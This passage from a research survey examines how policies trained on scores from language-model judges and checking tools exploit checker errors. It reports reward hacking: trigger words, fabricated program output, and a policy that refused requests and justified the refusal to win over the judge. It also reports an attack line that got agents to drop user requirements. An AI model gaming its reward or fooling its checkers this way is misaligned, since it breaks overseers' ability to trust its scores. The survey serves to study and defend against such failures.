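| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
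| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10 percent of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything that contains a polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything that contains a word associated with programming | 0.6 | 2.0 |

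The policies learned to avoid the formatting mark and then improved almost as if the checker were perfect. Systematic false positives did far more harm. When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100 percent within about 50 steps. Nearly every response in a group then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. The policy put the polite word in front of mostly sound arithmetic, but with the programming word it wrote something that looked like code and made up the program's output.

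To explain why one word caused a plateau and the other a collapse, Egashira and colleagues measured whether responses with a given trigger tend to be truly better or worse than the rest of their group. They trained a separate model for each of 51 short phrases. Rewarding a phrase common in bad responses led to collapse, while rewarding one common in good responses led to a plateau. Phrases both rare and linked to bad responses tended to disappear before they could do harm.

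A simple inequality captures much of this. Suppose a share $a_t$ of the responses with the trigger are good, and a share $a_0$ of those without it. The judge is accurate except that it passes bad responses with the trigger at rate $f$. Responses with the trigger then pass at rate $a_t + (1-a_t)f$, which is higher than $a_0$ when

$$f > \frac{a_0 - a_t}{1 - a_t}$$

If the trigger ruins the response, so that $a_t = 0$, training favours it only if it works more often than the policy succeeds without it, and that threshold rises as the policy improves. This is consistent with the results when the programming word earned a reward only some of the time. At 80 percent, the Qwen model began to collapse and then recovered, and at 50 percent, training was close to normal. If the trigger doesn't affect quality, so that $a_t = a_0$, training favours it for any $f$ above zero.

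The checker's error rate before training therefore predicts little. When Egashira and colleagues halved the zone of accepted near misses, so that it covered only answers on one side of the correct one, the checker made fewer errors at first but the training results were worse, especially for OLMo.

Policies also find weaknesses that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which 94 percent of a policy's responses became the same stock phrase because the judge accepted it. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly to empty responses. Not every false positive is exploitable, though. In one study, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without affecting accuracy on new problems.

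Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that a stronger judge can hide the problem. They trained small text-only judges to imitate a larger one, then trained policies on the small judges' scores. When the small judges didn't reason, their scores for the policies rose while the larger judge's scores fell, so the failure was visible. With reasoning judges, the larger judge's scores rose too. But one of these policies, a Llama-3.1-8B model, had learned a formula for declining the request and justifying the refusal to the judge. It won about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a benchmark that used a different judge, GPT-4.1. Before training, the two kinds of small judge had agreed with the larger one about equally.

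### Do misreading and overruling depend on the response?

If judges misread tool output at random, the scaling result applies and the damage is modest. But if their errors depend on the response, the policy may learn to cause them. Experiments have measured parts of this process, but the effect on a trained policy is inferred from those parts.

Kate and colleagues found that models read long tool output less accurately than short output. A policy that writes programs partly controls how much they print, so it could learn to produce long logs that the judge misreads, but whether it would is unknown. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that passed wrong answers whose length fell within a set range, and the policies mostly failed to exploit it. The false positive rate usually stayed below 30 percent, though it reached about 50 percent for wider ranges. Producing longer output than usual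 may be easier to learn than hitting a narrow range.

A policy trained on scores from a judge that favors its own beliefs would presumably learn to repeat the judge's misconceptions, even when the judge is given a correct tool result. This is the best-supported case, because several judges in Lee, Hwang and colleagues' answer-key experiment often passed answers that matched their own beliefs and contradicted the reference.

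The judges that Brown and colleagues tested deferred more often to a confident reviewer's note than to a hesitant one, but the note came from outside the response. A judge may be more suspicious of a response that itself claims to be correct, although the policies that Liu and colleagues trained did well by making such claims.

**An explanation that disputes the tool.** None of these experiments tested such an explanation, but the inequality shows what to expect if it works. Suppose half of a policy's poems are long enough, with or without a note disputing the count, and the note leads the judge to overrule a correct "too short" in 30 percent of cases. Poems with the note pass 65 percent of the time and poems without it 50 percent, so training favours the note. Once every poem has one, the false positive rate $f$ is 0.3 and $J$ is 0.7, so the policy still learns to write longer poems, but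 more slowly. The greater danger is that the policy then finds wordings that work more often. As $f$ approaches 1, $J$ approaches zero, and the word count no longer affects the reward.

Even errors that look random may not be random. Yorke's judge mostly changed its verdict in close cases, and how close a case is depends on the response. The near-miss experiment suggests that if a judge often passes a 340-word poem, the policy could learn to write poems that are slightly too short.

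### Has anyone trained a policy on a tool-using judge?

Gupta and Joshi searched for studies published up to September 2026 and concluded that training studies of agentic verification do not yet exist. Xu and colleagues used TIR-Judge to choose among finished answers and left training a policy with it to future work. Choosing the best of several answers also favours responses that fool the judge, but it doesn't make the policy write more of them.

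Wang, Xu and colleagues' Agent World Model comes closest to answering this question. Its agents scored highest when GPT-5 set their reward after reading a checking program's findings, so a judge that reads tool output can supply a useful reward. But GPT-5 didn't call the tools itself, and the published results don't show whether it misread or overruled the findings more often as training went on. A training run could test this by recording the tool's results and the judge's verdicts at the start and the end.

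Plesner and colleagues trained policies on scores from judges that had no tool output. The judges read a program and its unit tests and predicted which tests would pass. A policy trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a peak score of 0.871, compared with 0.900 for training on the real test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704, then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave kept rising. There was only one run per judge. A judge that has the test results but uses its own prediction whenever the two differ would put the policy in much the same position.

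### ExecuCritic: a critic that counts only when it agrees with the tests

A developer could avoid the problem by training on deterministic verdicts alone, but a pass or fail says little about where a long program went wrong. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, add a learned critic and limit its influence. The policy writes eight programs for each prompt, and a sandbox runs the tests. The critic predicts whether each program will pass and describes the likely fault. The policy then learns from

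$$\tilde A_i = A_i + w\,\rho\,S_i$$

where $A_i$ is the program's test result relative to the group, $S_i$ is the critic's score relative to the group, and $w$ is a fixed weight of 0.5. The factor $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the test results and the critic's scores within that group. A critic that ranks the programs as the tests do gets its full weight, and one whose ranking is unrelated to the tests gets none. If it ranks them backwards, its contribution changes sign.

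During training, the average correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.71. At 0.71, the critic can adjust a test result but seldom reverse it. If four of the eight programs pass, a failing program has $A_i = -1$. Even if the critic rates it one standard deviation above average, the total is about −0.65, so the policy still learns to avoid it.

With Qwen3-8B, the full system solved an average of 48.3 percent of problems on six programming benchmarks. Giving the critic full weight even when it disagreed with the tests lowered this to 46.0, and leaving the critic out of the policy's reward lowered it to 45.2. Most of the critic's benefit therefore depended on checking it against the tests. Cao and He saw no reward hacking, although 400 training steps may be too few to rule it out. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit biases researchers had planted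 in a judge.

The critic in ExecuCritic predicts test results rather than reading them, so these figures don't measure misreading. The same formula could be applied to a judge that reads tool output, giving its score less weight where it disagrees with the tool. But this would also reduce the judge's weight when the judge is right and the tool is wrong. The formula can't help when the tool gives every response in the group the same result, because the correlation is then undefined. If the developer treats it as zero, the judge has no influence on those prompts, where the tool's results give the policy nothing to learn from.

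## Which designs keep the tool's guarantee?

The table lists ways a developer can divide the scoring between a tool and a judge, ordered from no freedom for the judge to complete freedom. The tool's verdict is $t$ and the judge's is $j$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

| Design | Score | What the score keeps | Errors that become more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program decides alone | $t$ | Every property the tool has | Adopting the tool's errors, and rejecting valid work that nobody foresaw |
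| A hard gate decides clear cases and the judge decides the rest | $t$ if clear, otherwise $j$ | Every property the tool has, but only in clear cases | Wrong "clear" verdicts that the judge can't correct, and judge errors in the unclear cases |
| Both must pass | $t \times j$ | No response passes if the tool fails it | Rejecting good responses |
| Weighted sum | $w\,t + (1-w)\,j$ | The tool's part of the score, which anyone can recheck | A generous judge making up for a failed test |
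| The judge reads everything and decides | $J(x, y, t)$ | Nothing for certain | Misreading and overruling |

The table applies only when the tool call is fixed in advance. If a model writes the call, even the first design's reliability depends on whether that call is correct.

### A program decides alone

In *OpenComputer*, checking programs agreed with people more often than a judge did, which is good evidence for fixed checks, but more than half of that lead came from repairing the programs. The developers ran an agent on 450 easy tasks and had a language model assess each criterion separately from the program. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong in 76 of these. Automatic repairs fixed 68 of the 76, most at the first attempt. On the 120 tasks that people also assessed, the repairs raised the programs' agreement with people from 85.2 to 94.1 percent, compared with 79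 percent for the judge.

In this procedure, the language model's disagreements led to corrected programs, which then applied the same rule to every response. The model never changed a score itself. A judge that overrules a faulty program corrects only that verdict, because the program still has the fault.

Some criteria have no mechanical test. For example, a program can confirm that a diagram contains an arrow but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects two particular boxes. The benchmark excludes 17 generated tasks for this kind of reason. Excluding them keeps the benchmark exact, but a policy trained on it would never earn a reward for meeting such criteria.

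A program can also enforce the wrong requirement. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study teams of agents that pass a user's requirements from one to another. The first agent copies each requirement word for word and translates it into a formula, such as a limit on the sum of two settings. A program then checks the team's final decision against the formulas. If the decision breaks one, the team gets one chance to repair it, and the program blocks the decision if it still fails the check.

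Whether the check helped depended on the model. With Qwen3-8B and no attacker, it cut the share of runs that ended in a violation from 56.2 to 14.6 percent. The share with a fully correct decision stayed at 43.8 percent, because the program mostly blocked bad decisions rather than replacing them with good ones. The larger gpt-oss-20b made correct decisions in 97.2 percent of runs without the check. With it, this fell to 63.9 percent, mainly because the first agent produced no usable formulas for 8 of the 36 tasks. Violations rose from 1 run to 4 because the program enforced formulas that misstated the request, though the difference could be chance.

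The program resisted persuasion, but the model that wrote its formulas didn't. When Chen and colleagues added to the request one line that withdrew a requirement, changed it, or told the agent to leave it out, gemma-4-12b's violation rate rose from 16.7 to 97.2 percent. They had also added a cryptographic signature to the list of formulas, which stopped anyone from altering the list afterwards but didn't protect against a list that was wrong when the agent wrote it.

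### The judge decides only what the program can't

*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang et al., 2026) presents FALCON, a system that tests whether code written by a model is secure. A language model called the attacker writes short scripts, or probes, that run the code on hostile inputs. For example, if a function should read files from only one folder, a probe might plant a file containing a marked string outside that folder and then try to read it through the function. A sandbox runs the probe and records a trace $\tau$, which includes the input, the return value, and any errors or side effects.

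The attacker doesn't state what the correct result would be. That is the verifier's job, and its deterministic core follows fixed rules in order:

$$V_{\text{core}}(\tau) = \begin{cases} \text{insecure} & \text{if the code crashed} \\ \text{insecure} & \text{if a detector fires} \\ \text{secure} & \text{if the trace meets fixed safety rules} \\ \text{uncertain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Each of the 21 detectors looks for one kind of event, such as the marked string appearing in the return value. A language-model judge reads only the uncertain traces and must call each one secure or insecure. It can't change a verdict the core has already reached. It never sees the code, so a comment claiming the code is safe can't influence it unless the program prints the comment.

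A badly written probe can make safe code look insecure, for example by opening the planted file itself and printing the marked string. Programs therefore check that each probe calls the real function and that the function caused the suspicious event. In a test on larger software projects, these checks rejected 11.4 percent of 24,515 probes.

Le and colleagues tested the verifier on inputs whose correct verdict was known. The figures are percentages.

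| Verifier | Violations missed | False alarms on safe runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core alone | 2.6 | 2.3 | 97.5 |
| Core, then GPT-5.2 for uncertain traces | 0.2 | 2.7 | 98.6 |
| Core, then GPT-5-mini for uncertain traces | 0.2 | 2.7 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.2 reads every trace | 0.2 | 23.9 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5-mini reads every trace | 23.5 | 19.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.2 reads the code, not the trace | 28.1 | 50.4 | 61.2 |

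With the gate, the choice of judge made almost no difference. GPT-5-mini missed nearly a quarter of the violations when it read every trace, but the full system missed almost none with the same model. However, no judge could bring the false alarm rate below the core's 2.3 percent, because no judge could overrule the core.

The core's 97.5 percent may overstate how well it works in practice, for two reasons. The detectors cover well-known types of weakness, so an unfamiliar type would leave more of the work to the judge. The test also supplied the inputs, whereas in ordinary use the attacker has to find them. On code by GPT-5.4, the strongest attacker exposed a violation in 20 percent of tasks with one probe and in 40 percent with 10 to 20 probes. A verdict of "secure" therefore means only that none of the probes exposed a violation.

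### Why FALCON trains on the core alone

Le and colleagues use the judge when a model repairs its own code, since an uncertain verdict would waste a round of repair. They leave the judge out of training. The security reward is 0 if the core finds a violation and 1 otherwise, including when the core is uncertain or no probe was valid. They reason that false alarms would repeatedly penalize correct code and push the policy towards defensive programs that do less of what the user asked.

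False alarms matter more than the 2.3 percent suggests, because one alarm on any probe fails the whole program. With eight probes and independent errors, the core would raise a false alarm on

$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^8 \approx 17\%$$

of secure programs. If GPT-5.2 read every trace, the figure would be 89 percent. But if it read only the uncertain traces, the figure would be about 20 percent, not much worse than the core alone. On these numbers, the measured error rate is a weak reason to leave the judge out. A better reason is that the judge's errors may depend on how a trace reads, which the policy can influence. Le and colleagues did not train a policy on the full verifier, so nobody knows how much difference it would make.

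By giving full reward for uncertain cases, the rule also creates systematic false positives, the type of error that did the most damage in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. A policy could learn to write flaws that no detector covers, or code that the probes can't run. Ordinary unit tests, which supply the other half of the reward, discourage the second strategy but not the first.

The results suggest this didn't happen on a large scale. After training, a policy with 7 billion parameters wrote code that was both correct and secure on 68.7 percent of new tasks. The figure was 57.1 percent with a static analyser as the security reward and 54.5 percent with a learned model that scores code for security. For a smaller policy, both of these rewards kept rising while performance on new tasks fell.

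In the repair experiment, the share of programs that passed hidden tests for both function and security rose from 61.3 to 86.6 percent over five rounds with FALCON's full verifier. When a language model judged the source code instead, the share it considered secure rose by 16 points, but results on the hidden tests did not improve.

### Both must pass

If a response passes only when both the tool and the judge pass it, the judge can add rejections but can't overturn the tool's. This design increases false rejections. If the tool rejects 2 percent of good responses and the judge rejects 15 percent, together they reject between 15 and 17 percent, depending on how much their errors overlap.

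*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to grade customer-service agents in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. Two agents might file the same dispute over a bank payment, but only one might tell the customer that the bank also needs written confirmation. Their final records would be identical, so the grader has to examine the conversation. A program checks, for example, the order of events and whether the submitted details match those the customer confirmed. A judge, GPT-5.6-sol, checks requirements that depend on meaning, such as whether the agent made a misleading promise.

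Agents reached the correct outcome in 582 of 840 runs, but only 116 of those runs also followed the required process. Of the other 466, the program alone rejected 38, the judge alone rejected 329, and both rejected 99. Requiring both to accept a run gives less protection than the rule's strictness suggests, because the program and the judge mostly check different requirements. A pass guarantees the order of events but not the disclosures, which only the judge assessed.

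One expert reviewed 120 of the conversations and agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 failing verdicts, but with only 23 of its 33 passing ones. The developers had used these conversations to refine the judge, so its accuracy on new ones may be lower. The chess judge's acceptances were also less reliable than its rejections.

Yu and colleagues also repair verdicts that contradict the judge's own findings. The judge lists each requirement as passed or failed, with evidence, and then gives an overall verdict. A program then applies three rules:

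- If any finding is a fail, the verdict becomes a fail.
- If the list has entries and all of them are passes, the verdict becomes a pass.
- If the list is empty, the original verdict stands.

This prevents errors like the one in *AJ-Bench* where the judge wrote that a file didn't exist but the recorded verdict was a pass. It uses few resources and is seldom needed. It changed 2 of 840 verdicts, and both runs had already failed for other reasons. With a different judge, it changed none of 720. The repair can't detect incorrect findings. The second rule also carries a risk, because it changes a fail to a pass if the judge omits its reason for failing the response.

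The fixed rules also had problems. One requires insurance agents to read a policy summary before checking whether the caller has authority to report a claim. This rule comes from a company's workflow, not the cited regulations, and agents broke it in 47 of the 466 rejected runs. Another forbids agents from submitting requests themselves, because the surrounding software normally does so. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 permission to submit, its fully successful runs fell from 25 to 1 out of 120. Removing the checks on how requests are submitted brought the number back to 22, so nearly all of the drop came from checks written for a different set-up.

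### Adding the scores

A weighted sum lets a good result on one part compensate for a bad result on another. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, use one to train models to follow detailed instructions. Code checks the hard constraints, which are length, format and keywords. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B, checks the soft ones, such as style and content. Each part scores 0 or 1, and the reward is their average:

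$$r = \frac{h + s}{2}$$

A poem earns 0.5 if it has the right style but is too short, or if it is long enough but has the wrong style. If the code's score has weight $w$, then $w$ must be above one half to guarantee that a response that meets the hard constraints beats one that doesn't. At exactly one half the two can tie, and below it the judge's score can reverse their order. Multiplying the code's score $h$ by the judge's score $s$ would give the joint pass rule. Peng and colleagues mention that option but don't report a comparison.

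The judge never sees the code's result, so it can't misread or overrule it. The division of labour also suits each part. In one test, the verifier had to pick the better of two responses. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, code chose correctly in 60.6 percent of pairs and QwQ-32B in 31.5 percent. When it broke only soft constraints, code managed 13.2 percent and the model 48.1. (The figures are below 50 presumably because ties count as misses.)

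Peng and colleagues then trained the same starting model with parts of the verifier removed. The table gives scores on three instruction-following tests.

| What the reward checks | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63.0 |
| Hard constraints by code, soft ones by QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72.0 |
| All constraints by QwQ-32B | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70.0 |
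| Soft constraints only, by QwQ-32B | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73.0 |
| Hard constraints only, by code | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59.0 |
| Hard constraints by code, soft ones by Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9 | 48.5 | 71.0 |

Using code alone as the reward gave the worst results on all three tests, and on CFBench the model scored lower than it had before training. About 78 percent of the constraints in the training data were soft, so this reward ignored most of them. A manual review found almost no errors in the scripts, which makes this result the strongest evidence here against relying on fixed checks alone.

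Adding code to a capable judge gave a smaller gain, 2 to 3 points over letting QwQ-32B check everything. On IFEval, the choice of judge mattered more than the use of code. The version that checked only soft constraints scored 1 point higher on CFBench than the full system, but that difference could easily be chance.

FALCON also supports mixing. When Le and colleagues averaged its reward with the learned security model's, the larger policy's success rate on new tasks rose to 77.3 percent, compared with 68.7 and 54.5 percent for the two rewards separately. Averaging the learned model with the static analyser gave only 56.9 percent. A learned score seems to add useful information when the score it is averaged with is reliable.

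### When the judge decides, measure its reading separately

A judge that reads everything and makes the decision can notice faults in the tool, as in Agent World Model. But this design guarantees nothing, so a developer has to measure the judge's errors separately from the tool's, which can be done with three comparisons.

The developer can run a fixed parser, a short program that turns the tool's output into a verdict by rule. If the parser's verdict is wrong, the fault lies in the tool or in the question put to it. If only the judge's verdict is wrong, the judge misread or overruled the output. Running the judge without the tool shows what it would have decided alone. The developer can also replace a correct output with a wrong one, keeping the response the same, to see how readily the judge adopts a false result.

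*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) uses all three. Its judges check whether an answer cites an internet standard that was still in force on a given date. The publisher keeps an exact record of which standards have replaced others, so the correct verdicts are known. The judges get the titles, dates and summaries of the older and newer documents, without the sentences that mention the replacement. In some tests, they also get a line from the record.

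The researchers compared the judges with a simple lookup program on 48 answers that cited a replaced standard. They then deleted half the replacements from the record, so 24 of the outdated standards appeared to be in force. The table shows how many outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Correct record (of 48) | No record (of 24) | Record with the replacement deleted (of the same 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
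| Lookup program | 48 | – | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 47 | 13 | 0 |

The first column shows that the judges made almost no reading errors when the record was correct, missing 1 of 192 outdated citations. In the other two columns, they often adopted the record's errors. Gemini could identify 23 of the 24 outdated standards from the documents, but caught only 1 when the record listed them as in force. An evaluation that used only a correct record would not have revealed this problem. The result held for a second random choice of deletions, although half of the cases were the same as in the first.

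The experiment also includes standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. Claude had a correct record listing them as in force, but overruled it in 4 of 48 cases and called the standard replaced. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, because an update can introduce a new version of a protocol.

Shah and colleagues count a judge's objection only if the judge gives the relevant reason. With no record, Claude found fault with 19 of 48 answers that cited the current standard, but never because it thought the standard was out of date. Counting those objections as false alarms would have made Claude look far worse at this task than it was.

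They also tried to get the judges to use the record more carefully. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges, but also brought back their false alarms. In another version, the judge could report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 outdated standards, while the other judges each did so for at most 3. Gemini, at least, could detect many conflicts that it had no way to report on a form without this option.

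The published counts suggest a better design for this task. A program would flag every standard that the record lists as replaced, without treating a missing entry as evidence. The judge would then assess the remaining answers from the documents, without seeing the record. With the damaged record, this design would have caught 47 of the 48 outdated citations for both Gemini and GPT-5.5, compared with 25 and 33, respectively, when the judges saw the same record. It would also have raised false alarms on 6 and 8 of the 48 updated standards, which the record had prevented.

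Chen and colleagues directly compared a language-model checker with a fixed parser. The program checked each decision against the formulas, and a language model received the same list and the same decision. The researchers recorded the model's verdict but never acted on it. In runs where an attacker tried to mislead one of the agents, Qwen3-8B made 61 decisions that broke a requirement. The program flagged 48 of them (78.7 percent), and the language-model checker flagged 36 (59.0 percent).

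The statistical test makes it possible to go further. Its p-value was below 0.001, which with these totals is possible only if the checker caught nothing that the program had missed. The 61 decisions therefore divide as follows:

| Result | Decisions | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Both flagged the violation | 36 | None |
| Only the program flagged it | 12 | The checker's reading or judgement |
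| Neither flagged it | 13 | The formulas, which misstated the request |

The checker missed 12 violations, a quarter of those its input was sufficient to reveal. A better checker could catch these, but catching the other 13 requires a better translation of the request. When the researchers supplied correct formulas, the program let no violations through. Among 28 acceptable decisions, the checker also raised 12 more false alarms than the program did.

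Qwen3-8B is a small model and ran without extended reasoning, so a current judge would probably do better. The two larger models made only 4 and 11 decisions that broke a requirement under the attacks tested, too few for a reliable comparison. Measuring a strong judge's reading error will probably require creating difficult cases deliberately, as Shah and colleagues did by deleting entries from the record.
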